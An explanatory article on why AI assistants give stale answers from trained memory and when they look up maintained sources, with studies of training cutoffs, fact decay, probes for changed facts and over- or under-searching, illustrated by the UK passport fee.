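# When an AI assistant should defer to a maintained source instead of its own memory

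## What does it mean for an assistant to defer to a maintained source?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. A fact in its answer can come from its language model, which the developer trained on a vast amount of text before release, or from a document that someone keeps up to date. The assistant may quote, restate or link to that document. It defers to a maintained source when it relies on the document for the answer rather than on what the model learned in training.

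Someone in Britain might ask an assistant in December 2026 what an adult passport costs. The GOV.UK page *Passport fees* lists a standard passport at £102 online and £115.50 by paper form. Until 8 April 2026 the online fee was £94.50, according to the government's announcement *New fees for passport applications*. Which online fee the assistant gives depends largely on where it gets its answer.

### Facts in the weights

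A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random. In training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right fragment more likely. As the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, learning in such a system just means updating the weights. After the model is trained on enough sentences that give the passport fee as £94.50, "£94.50" becomes a likely answer to a question about the fee.

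Parametric memory is the information a model can produce without looking anything up. Augenstein (2025) calls it parametric knowledge in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. This memory has no entry for the passport fee that an editor could find and correct, and its contents carry no date or source. Developers train models on raw text rather than a curated database of facts, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) point out in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, so the weights encode frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly. Frequency is a poor guide to whether a fact still holds. A fee that appeared on thousands of travel pages for a year may well be encoded more strongly than the fee that replaced it last month.

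The model's weights stop changing once the developer releases it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrates the usual process with an imaginary coding assistant. The developer trains it on data up to some date, freezes the weights, evaluates the result and deploys it, and people then use the frozen model for months. Telling such a model that the fee has gone up does not change its weights. Some assistants appear to remember earlier chats, but according to Transformer, they are consulting notes in a separate database, much as they would an attached file.

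Developers have several reasons not to change a released model's weights. Retraining from scratch is prohibitively expensive, as Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) note in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. Resuming training on newer text costs less, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, warn of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages what the model had already learned, though Öncel and colleagues are more optimistic on this point. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of updating a deployed model. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all apply to one exact set of weights, and a model with different weights has not passed them. Businesses that build on a model also want it to stay the same. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that it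 does not alter the weights behind an existing model name and that it releases updated versions under new names. New facts therefore reach parametric memory only when a developer releases another model.

### The training cutoff

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. It falls before the release date, often by months, and models with very different cutoffs are available at the same time. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* listed cutoffs of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026.

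The passport fee rose from £94.50 to £102 on 8 April 2026. Sonnet 5's data ends before the rise, so it would most likely answer £94.50 from memory. GPT-6 Astra's data runs three weeks past the rise, long enough to include some pages with £102 but many more with older figures. The fee was £88.50 in February 2025, so three models with different data cutoffs could give three different answers, each correct at some time.

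A model can also have more than one cutoff date. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* distinguishes the training data cutoff, the end of all the data used, from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025. The same distinction probably explains why Haiku 4.5 is listed with February 2025 in the comparison above but July 2025 in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The passport fee rose on 10 April 2025, between those two dates, so it is hard to guess whether Haiku would give the old fee or the new one. How much this matters depends on how quickly the fact changes.

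### How a document reaches the model

The context is the text a model receives while answering: the developer's instructions, the user's message, the conversation so far and any documents. Retrieval means fetching documents by web search or from a fixed collection and adding them to the context.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes how Claude searches the web. Given a question, the model generates either an answer or a search query. If it generates a query, Anthropic's servers run it and return results, each with a title, an address and an indication of when the site last changed. In the basic version, all of this text goes into the context; in newer versions, the model first writes a small program that filters out irrelevant results. The model can search again, though a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches. It then writes its answer, with citations that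 each quote up to 150 characters of the source.

Deferring to a source doesn't change the model's weights. An assistant that has fetched the GOV.UK page can answer £102 because the figure is in its context. If the user opens a new conversation tomorrow and the assistant doesn't search, it may well answer £94.50 again. Even during the first conversation, the model has both figures available, one from the page and one from training. Augenstein calls such a clash a context-memory conflict.

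### What makes a source maintained

A maintained source is a document that an identifiable owner keeps up to date. It has a current version, a date from which that version applies, and a way to replace statements that are no longer true. A retrieved page may not be a maintained source, since retrieval can fetch anything, including pages that have been wrong for years.

*Passport fees* (2026), staff guidance from Britain's HM Passport Office, has all four. It names the office and gives a contact for reporting factual errors. It carries a version number, 61.0, and the date 8 April 2026, when the new fees took effect. A section near the top lists the changes from the previous version. A companion page, *Application fees and refunds*, has a running log of updates, including fee changes in February 2023, April 2024, April 2025 and April 2026. The newest entry, from 4 November 2026, concerns free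 applications and refunds. So an official who saved a copy of version 61.0 in April can tell from the log that the fees still stand but the passages on free applications and refunds need checking.

The marks need not all be on one page. The public fee table on GOV.UK lists the amounts without a date, so a reader has to get the date from the announcement or the staff guidance. Legislation sets the fee that all these pages give, and HM Passport Office has no power to adjust it for a particular customer.

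The official label for a prescription medicine is a maintained source. It names the company responsible for it and gives the date of its last revision. When new evidence changes the safe dose, the company and the regulator replace the old text. An undated blog post about the same medicine may have been just as accurate when its author wrote it, and much easier to read, but a reader can't tell when that was or whether the author has updated it since. If the safe dose has fallen, the post probably still recommends the old one.

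An official source is not necessarily a maintained one. The government's news story *Proposed changes to passport application fees* gives a rise in the online adult fee from £75.50 to £82.50, which took effect in 2023. The figures were right, but a news story records what a government announced at the time, and its publisher has no reason to rewrite it after each later rise. The story is now a stale document, meaning a genuine one whose content later events have superseded. The announcement of the £102 fee will also become stale when the fee next changes.

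### Seven ways to answer one question

Asked for the current adult passport fee, an assistant could respond in any of these ways.

- Answer from memory: "An adult passport costs £94.50 if you apply online."
- Answer from memory with a warning: "It was £94.50 online as of my training data, but the fee changes often, so check GOV.UK before you pay."
- Link-only answer: "You can find the current fee on the GOV.UK passport fees page", followed by the link.
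- Quotation: "GOV.UK lists 'Adult (16 and over) standard 34-page passport' at '£102' online and '£115.50' by paper form", with the link.
- Cited paraphrase: "If you're applying online from within the UK, a standard adult passport is £102. The paper form costs £13.50 more", with a link to the page the figures came from.
- Split answer: "The price depends on how you apply. Online is cheaper than on paper, and you'll pay more if you apply from abroad or need the passport urgently. Today's amounts are on GOV.UK", with the link.
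- Abstaining: "I don't know what the fee is at the moment."

The link-only answer, the quotation, the cited paraphrase and the split answer all defer to the maintained source for the amount. They differ in who reads the source. With a quotation or a cited paraphrase, the assistant has opened the page, so the user doesn't have to. A link-only answer leaves all the reading to the user, and a split answer leaves the user to look up only the part that changes. The warning only partly defers, because it points to GOV.UK but still puts the remembered figure first.

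A cited paraphrase is based on a document that was in the model's context when it wrote the answer. If an assistant writes "£94.50" from memory and links to the GOV.UK page without opening it, the answer looks like a cited paraphrase but still comes from memory, and anyone who follows the link will find a different number.

### What can go wrong

The model's memory may be stale or false. The answer "£94.50" is stale because it was true in the training data but no longer is. A false answer was never true, as when a model gives the child's fee for an adult.

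The document may be stale, or the assistant may misread it. An assistant that finds the 2023 news story may accurately quote its outdated fee of £82.50. Even on the right page, it may miss the conditions attached to a fee. £102 is the wrong figure for a British citizen living in Spain, for example, because the online fee from overseas is £116.50. The GOV.UK table lists "Free" in every column for people born on or before 2 September 1929, but a note further down excludes urgent applications and the 54-page frequent traveller passport. An assistant that restated the table without the note would mislead anyone in that age group who wanted either one.

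The user may also never reach the document. People skip links, links break, and a voice assistant may be unable to share a link.

| Response | Stale or false memory | Stale or misread document | User never reaches the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | Full risk | No risk, as no document plays a part | No added risk, though the user has no pointer for checking |
| Memory with a warning | Full risk unless the user checks | Only if the user checks the wrong page or misreads it | The warning achieves nothing |
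| Link only | Small: a link written from memory may be dead or wrong | The user may land on an old page or misread the right one | The user has no answer at all |
| Quotation | Little | An old page, or a line cut off from its conditions | The user has the figure but cannot see what surrounds it |
| Cited paraphrase | Little, if the assistant read the page | An old page, a dropped condition or a wrong restatement | The user has an answer, but any error in it goes unnoticed |
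| Split answer | Only in the part treated as stable | The user may misread the changeable part | The user understands the fee structure but lacks the amount |
| Abstaining | None | None | Likely, as the assistant has pointed to nothing |

Every row has a drawback, so the choice of response has to depend on the question and on how much harm a mistake would do. That harm can vary even within the passport example. Someone who applies online after hearing "£94.50" will see the correct fee before paying, so the mistake does little harm. Someone who applies by post may write a cheque for £107, the old price of a paper application. That cheque is £8.50 short, and HM Passport Office won't consider an application until it receives the full fee.

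## Which trained facts go out of date, and can the model tell?

Whether a remembered fact is stale depends on how often facts of that kind change and on how old the model's information is. On many subjects, that information is older than the training cutoff, sometimes by years. The model can also give a stale answer as confidently as a correct one.

### Why one cutoff date misleads

People go on writing about a change long after it happens. A new passport fee appears on a few news sites in the week it takes effect, and over the next two years on travel blogs, forums and airline help pages. A developer that collects text two months after the rise gets only the earliest of these pages, so training data covers the last months before the cutoff less fully. Anthropic's "reliable knowledge cutoff" allows for this by giving a date earlier than the end of the data. But for Claude Fable 5.1, released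 on 1 September 2026, Anthropic gives June 2026 for both. It now lists June 2026 for all four of its current models, including the smallest. The data may well be better than it was, but people had not finished writing about May 2026 by June, so coverage of the last months must still be somewhat thinner.

Old copies of pages cause a larger error. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) traced this problem in models that are now several generations old. The study collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and checked which month's version each model predicted best. RedPajama's developers trained it on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it best predicted the articles as they stood in 2019. Falcon-RW was trained on web data up to February 2023 that excluded Wikipedia's own site. It best predicted versions from around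 January 2020, which it had learned from other sites that copy Wikipedia.

Cheng and colleagues then searched the training text and found two causes. New releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contain much old material. The software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so several versions of one article can end up in the data, most of them out of date. For New York Times articles, the boundary fell where the developers' data ended. Newspapers rarely rewrite old articles, whereas old versions of a maintained source remain across the web. A model's memory is therefore most likely to be out of date for documents that people update.

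*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a partial remedy. When two pages nearly matched, the corpus's developers kept the one crawled more recently, and fewer than 20% of the pages from around 2020 survived. This method removes an old copy of the GOV.UK fee page but not a blog post that quotes the old fee, because the post isn't a near-copy of a newer page.

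Training in stages complicates this further. A developer may train a model first on a huge amount of general web text, then on a smaller selection that is newer on some subjects but not others. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for both stages of its OLMo 2 models, so outsiders can see the effect. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, worked out the year implied by the models' verb tenses. Between the two stages, it moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. The second stage moved the tenses forward two years with a small share of the data, but most of the models' facts presumably still came from the first stage.

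### Measuring where knowledge ends

LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues released in November 2025, estimates a model's cutoff from its answers to questions about the news. Its developers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then picked by hand the 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted, about seven for each week. A typical question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The tested model either answers or writes "I don't know", and another model scores the answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. An algorithm then searches the scores in date order for points where the average suddenly drops.

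Grok-4, from xAI, scored about 1.7 on events up to late 2024. Its score then fell, and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. It declined to answer nearly half the questions about the 22 months in between. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 is close to where the model's training data stops, but it is a poor guide to how much the model can say about 2024. The score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped once, ten months before its stated cutoff.

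| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Drops in LLMLagBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |
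| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier, partial drops mark separate training phases, but their results give some reason to doubt this. Eleven of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop dated either 19 or 26 February 2023, and that many companies are unlikely to have finished a training phase at almost the same time. The models may share a source of web text that thins out around then, or the questions may get harder from that point. The final drops vary much more from model to model and are probably better evidence.

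The boundary of a model's knowledge also depends on the subject. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as the inflation rate for June 2023 or a company's month-end share price. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on figures after mid-2021, although it could answer many questions about news from 2023. Far more sites repeat a headline than a monthly exchange rate. For GPT-5, however, the measured boundary and OpenAI's stated cutoff were both in the third quarter of 2024.

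Tests that locate a model's training cutoff constantly need new questions, because a set that ends in October 2025 cannot locate a cutoff in June 2026. *FinCutBench* (2026) has 200 questions on finance and public affairs for every month up to September 2026, half of them in Chinese.

### How fast different facts age

A gap of two years between a model's stated cutoff and its real information ruins some answers and leaves others untouched. A simple formula shows how much depends on the kind of fact. Suppose facts of one kind change at an average rate of r times a year. Divide each year into n short intervals. The chance of a change in any one interval is about r/n, so the chance of getting through t years without a change is about (1 − r/n)^(nt). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

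e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. The rates in this table are illustrative. They are round numbers, not measurements.

| Fact | Illustrative rate (r) | Still true after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point of water at sea level | 0.0001 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Who heads a government | 0.2 (one change in five years) | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| A price | 1 (one change a year) | 61% | 37% | 5% |

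The British passport fee has gone up about once a year lately, so a rate of 1 is about right for it.

The time t runs from the date of the model's latest information on the subject, which may be well before its stated cutoff. Suppose a model has a cutoff of June 2026, and someone asks it in December 2026 who heads a certain government. If its information about that country goes up to June, t is 0.5 years and the name it remembers is 90% likely to be current. If that information stops two years earlier, t is 2.5 years and the probability falls to 61%. For a remembered price, the probability is 61% at 0.5 years and 8% at 2.5 years.

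Under the same formula, the chance that a fact is out of date reaches 5% after roughly 0.05/r years. That is 19 days for the price, three months for the head of government and about 500 years for the boiling point. Claude Fable 5.1 was released at least two months after its training cutoff. If prices change once a year on average, about 15% of those in its memory were already wrong on the day of release.

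Real changes don't arrive at random, although the formula assumes they do. Passport fees tend to go up in spring, so a fee learned in January is fairly likely to be right in March but probably wrong by May. Elections also follow a calendar. The formula also assumes that the model had the fact right initially. If the chance of that is a, the chance that the answer is correct today is a × e^(−rt).

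Choosing r can be hard because a question may seem to be about biology, which changes slowly, when its answer depends on a regulation. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, but the model applied older American standards, which tolerate more lead, and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

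### Stale answers and invented ones

When a model gives the wrong passport fee, the answer may be invented or out of date. Models tend to invent plausible answers when they have learned little about a subject, whereas they give outdated answers when they have learned it well from text that is now old.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether anything in a model separates the two or indicates that a fact has changed since training. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, who coaches a team, who chairs an organisation and who owns a company. Each question named a year between 2010 and 2026. They used the database Wikidata for the exact dates on which each person or owner took over and left. They sorted the answers from six open models into classes and analysed five of those classes. The examples below come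 from Llama 2, whose training cutoff was September 2022.

| Class | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Who chaired the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Who owned Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
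| Stale recall | Yes | Who coached Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Confabulation | Yes | Who coached NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

Llama 2's answer that Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania was still true at the model's training cutoff and went out of date afterwards. Its answer that Tuchel coaches Paris Saint-Germain was already out of date by the cutoff, as one would expect if old pages outnumber new ones in the training data. Both answers are stale, since each was true in some of the text the model learned from. Its answer that Bilić coaches Lokomotiva counts as invented, because Wikidata doesn't list him among the club's coaches.

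The researchers then measured confidence using entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many. Average entropy was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. High entropy is therefore some warning that an answer is confabulated, but a much weaker warning that it is stale. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale recalls on average, with a range of 37% to 72% across the models. Nearly a third of stale recalls came with more confidence than the median correct answer.

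Asking the model the same question ten times and checking whether the answers agree doesn't help much either. This can expose an invented coach, because the name may change each time. But a model that learned Tuchel's name in training will give it every time, and the agreement makes the answer look reliable even if he has since left.

### A probe that detects changed facts

As a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A probe is a small program that multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples whose labels they know. If the probe then scores new examples correctly, the activations must contain information about the label, even if the model doesn't use it.

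Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe for each model to tell questions about changed facts from questions about unchanged ones, and tested it on facts it had not seen. The probes had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question about a changed fact than to one about an unchanged fact, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Eleven other methods, which rely on a model's confidence or on signs that an answer is correct, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. Even a good probe will raise many false alarms if few of the facts people ask about have changed, so an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten alarms are right.

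A probe could raise its score on this test by using the year in the question, because a question about 2025 is more likely to involve a changed fact than one about 2012. The researchers therefore restricted the test to years after each model's cutoff, which lowered AUROC by 0.07 on average and left scores of 0.83 to 0.95.

The method works even though no model can contain information about events after its training data ended, so the probe must pick up something that correlates with later change. One candidate is turnover, since a club that has had six coaches in the training data will probably have a seventh soon. The researchers similarly interpret the signal as competition between several remembered names, because when they artificially strengthened it, the model became less likely to give the outdated name and, in most cases, slightly more likely to give the current one.

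Turnover can't be the whole explanation if another of their experiments holds up. They asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. The probe score was higher for the older model in at least 97.5% of comparisons, even though a club's turnover is the same for both. But the largest comparison used 985 questions, more than a quarter of the set, and the researchers had held back only a fifth of the facts for testing. The probes had therefore probably trained on many of the facts in that comparison.

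The signal has little effect on the models' answers. When the researchers erased it from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 answers changed. To use the signal, a developer would have to read it with a probe and have the assistant search whenever the probe's score was high.

Nobody has shown that this would work in a current assistant. The six models tested have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, and Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the largest models. Even the best of the six gave a stable-correct answer to only 763 of the 3,511 questions, and one produced 18 stale recalls, too few for a firm estimate. All four kinds of fact are about who holds a position or owns a company, with exact dates for each change. Prices, doses and laws may behave differently. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which OpenAI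 has for ChatGPT but a hospital or bank using ChatGPT over the internet does not.

### Does it help to tell the model the date?

Developers often put today's date in a model's instructions. A model that has both the date and its training cutoff could in principle work out how old its information is. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the date affects only some of a model's behaviour.

They measured a model's "current year" by asking it directly, and also by giving it the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and checking whether it continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". The implied year is the first one for which the present and future tenses together are more likely than the past. In 13 models without conversational training, the implied year was within about ten months of the real cutoff on average. The *Dated Data* method was off by 2.7 years on the same models, partly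 because Cheng and colleagues set out to measure the age of the text a model had absorbed, not the date of its newest page.

The researchers then told a small OLMo 2 model that it was some other year, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. When asked, the model repeated the year it had been given 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Larger models did better, though even the best one's tenses matched in only 53% of cases. The test included years that an assistant would never need to be told, such as 1900. When the year was 2029, a few years past the cutoff, the tenses did match. An assistant that is told it is 2026 may therefore get its tenses right, but knowing the date doesn't give it any newer facts.

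A smaller test in the same study measured stale answers more directly. The researchers asked OLMo 2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Winter Olympics or the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. They marked an answer as current if it was right at the model's own cutoff, around 2023. Before conversational training, the models gave the current answer 4% of the time and a real but older one 81% of the time. After it, they gave the current answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time. These are small models, and a leading assistant would surely know where the last Olympics were held. But larger models probably also tend towards older answers on subjects that few people write about, because each earlier answer has had more years to spread.

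### What happens to "look it up when unsure"

A developer might tell an assistant to search whenever it is unsure of an answer. This should catch a fair share of invented answers, because a model tends to have low confidence in those. It will miss many stale answers, because a model that has seen a price of "£94.50" on a thousand travel pages is likely to be confident in it even after the price changes.

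Models are also unreliable when they report what they know, sometimes claiming too little and sometimes too much. Qian and colleagues let each model attach "I know this value" or "I do not know this value" to its answer. GPT-5 got 76% of the economic figures right but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right on 61% of those it said it didn't know. If it searched whenever it said it didn't know, it would often look up a figure it already had right. Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming to know figures for nearly two years past the point where its answers became no better than guesses. Under the same rule, it would give those guesses without searching.

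Strong models recognise some questions as beyond their knowledge, but a good record on recent news is weak evidence that a model will notice a stale price. GPT-5 disclaimed nearly every figure from after its cutoff, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about news after December 2024. However, the figures were dated, and most of the news questions were about events with no earlier version to confuse with the new one. "How much is a passport?" mentions no date, and the model can answer it with an old price from its training data.

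An assistant should search when the answer could have changed since the model learned it, however sure the model is. To judge this, it needs today's date and its training cutoff, which the developer can supply, and a rough idea of how often such facts change. In the LLMLagBench comparison, no model gave a later cutoff than its developer did, so a model that has to guess its own cutoff will probably guess too early. That is safer than guessing too late, because it makes the information seem older than it is and leads to a few extra searches. A search helps only if the document it finds is current.

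The rule leads to many searches that turn up nothing new. If a country's head of government changed once every five years, for example, about nine in ten searches for that fact six months after the training cutoff would only confirm the model's answer. The assistant can't tell in advance which searches will reveal a change. Low confidence is still a good reason to search when a fact is rare. The boiling point of an obscure solvent won't go out of date, but the model may give a wrong figure if it appeared only twice in the training data. A passport fee can change, so it needs checking even when the model's confidence is high.

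## When do assistants look things up instead of answering from memory?

In most assistants, the model's output determines whether the assistant searches the web. When a user asks what a passport costs, the model generates an answer, a search query or a statement that it doesn't have the answer. After each search, it again generates one of these three.

Training makes a model more likely to write a search query after some questions than after others. Any judgement about whether its memory is good enough is part of that learned tendency, so no separate program has to check whether the model knows the fee. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may state the judgement, but it can still be wrong.

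An assistant over-searches when it looks up something it already remembered correctly, or something it couldn't learn from any document. It under-searches when it answers from memory but the information there is missing, false or out of date.

| | Memory has the right answer | Memory is missing, false or stale |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | Correct and quick | Under-searching: probably a wrong answer |
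| Searches | Over-searching: the same answer, later and at more cost | Correct, if the search finds a good source |
| Abstains | The user goes without an answer the model had | Honest, but a search might have found the answer |

### Familiar facts and recent news

From about 2023, researchers mostly studied the choice between looking things up and answering from memory by building systems that retrieved documents only when needed. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) instead tested five commercial products with the search tools their vendors supply.

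The researchers used a language model to write 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the tested models' training cutoffs. One of these was about which precious metal's price had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were about familiar facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question had a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". An ideal assistant would search for answers to the news questions and answer the familiar ones without searching.

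Two scores measure how close an assistant comes to this. Each is an average over questions graded from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions. The assistant gets +1 if it searches and answers correctly, and 0 if it searches without success. If it doesn't search, it gets −1, unless it answers correctly and its stated reason holds up, which earns 0. The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the familiar questions. The assistant gets +1 for a correct and well-reasoned answer from memory, and −1 if it searches or abstains.

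| Product | Searched on news questions | Searched on familiar questions | Net Awareness Score | Knowledge Integrity Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast came close to searching only when they needed to. With search available, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the news questions rose from 37% to 83%, and Grok's from 24% to 83%. Mistral Small searched far too rarely. It answered correctly 38 of the 39 times it searched, but it didn't search on 152 questions, and on 90 of those it chose "Not enough information to answer".

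The Knowledge Integrity Scores are lower than they should be. GPT-5 mini and Grok each searched on only 2 of the 200 familiar questions, and Mistral searched on none. Their scores are no higher than 0.80 mainly because another language model judged their stated reasons and rejected many of them. Nobody checked that model's judgments against human ratings. Without them, the three scores rise to between 0.97 and 0.99.

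Several faults make the comparison between products rough. Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to tell every model to search only for current information or obscure facts, but their code never sent that instruction to GPT-5 mini. Grok received it, along with a stray line about invoices, and still searched on 90% of the news questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained after 79 of its 124 recorded searches, often explaining that the date was in the future or fictional, so the search results may never have reached its final answer. The code also marked every Gemini response as a search. Some of the news questions have wrong answer keys or refer to an unnamed "article". The models are small or inexpensive, date from 2024 and 2025, and answered each question only once.

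GPT-5 mini, Grok and Mistral all searched more often when a news question contained a hint of time, such as "2025" or "recent". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of news questions with a hint and 82% of those without, Grok on 99% and 77%, and Mistral on 34% and 2%. About 58% of the news questions contained a hint, compared with one of the 200 familiar questions. GPT-5 mini's Net Awareness Score was 0.83 on questions with a hint and 0.58 on the rest, and Grok's was 0.85 and 0.57. A question like "How much is a passport?" contains no hint, because people who want today's price seldom say so.

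### Facts that have changed since training

A passport fee, unlike one day's fall in a metal price, has older values that a model could give by mistake. For *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) wrote 288 questions about facts like this, such as who currently runs a company that changed chief executives after the tested models' cutoffs. In August 2026, Kale put the questions to four models for a revised version of the paper, allowing each model up to two searches per question.

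| Model | Questions it didn't search on | Correct overall | Correct when given Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36 (12.5%) | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 (9%) | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 23 (8%) | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 (6%) | 66% | 88% |

Every answer the models gave without searching was wrong. They skipped fairly few of the searches they needed, but Kale's questions used words like "currently" or "as of now", which make the need to search obvious. Given what Pathirage and Srijomkwan found about hints of time, models would presumably miss more changed facts if the questions left those words out. Neither study tested this, although most people would leave those words out when asking about a passport.

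The last column comes from a simpler system that runs a Google search for every question, has the model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, and then asks for an answer based on the summary. Missed searches explain only part of its lead. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had correctly answered all 18 questions for which it skipped the search, it would have reached about 72%, still far below the simpler system's 88%. Search quality probably explains much of the remaining gap. When Kale examined wrong answers that followed a search, more than 80% were due to badly worded queries or poor or outdated sources. The two systems also use different search engines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching every time.

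### When is a search needless?

Kale also asked the models 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, each tied to a particular date. The models could have learned all of these facts in training, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still searched on 681 of the questions. Without a search tool, it got 438 of those 681 wrong. Searching corrected 295 of these errors but also turned 33 correct answers into wrong ones.

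The other 210 searches only confirmed a correct answer. In hindsight they count as over-searching, but a model that gets little more than a third of such questions right has little basis for skipping any of them. At $10 per thousand searches, Haiku's searches also cost only about 2.5 cents per corrected answer, before the cost of processing the extra text.

Both studies tested GPT-5 mini. It searched on 1% of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's familiar questions and about 78% of Kale's old facts. It could answer 99% of the familiar questions from memory but only 52% of Kale's. It evidently searches more when a fact is obscure, as well as when it is recent. That is a sensible way to avoid invented answers, but it misses well-known facts that have changed, because a model's confidence is a poor guide to those.

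Kale's results for the two larger models on these older facts conflict, which makes them hard to use. GPT-5 answers 75.5% of the questions correctly from memory according to one table, but at most 47% according to the figures in another. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 have a similar discrepancy.

Accuracy was lower on questions where a model searched more. Haiku was right on 79% of the old facts when it didn't search, 78% when it searched once and 35% when it searched twice. Kale takes the general pattern as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can do harm. A simpler explanation is that a model searches again when the question is hard and the first results didn't help.

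Searching also made the models' stated confidence less reliable. Kale had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 1 and compared the ratings with how often their answers were right. The average gap between Haiku's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.14 without a search tool to 0.26 with one, and the other three models also became overconfident. Developers who use stated confidence to decide which answers need a second check can therefore expect this method to work less well when search is on.

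### Questions that no document can answer

Searching can do more harm when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, put together 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the American state). The right response is to say that the question can't be answered as asked, or to ask what the user means.

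Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search. On answerable questions, search raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable ones, the share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one very small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight declined by about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one of them improved slightly. For most of these models, search reduced correct abstentions, but by much less than it improved accuracy on answerable questions.

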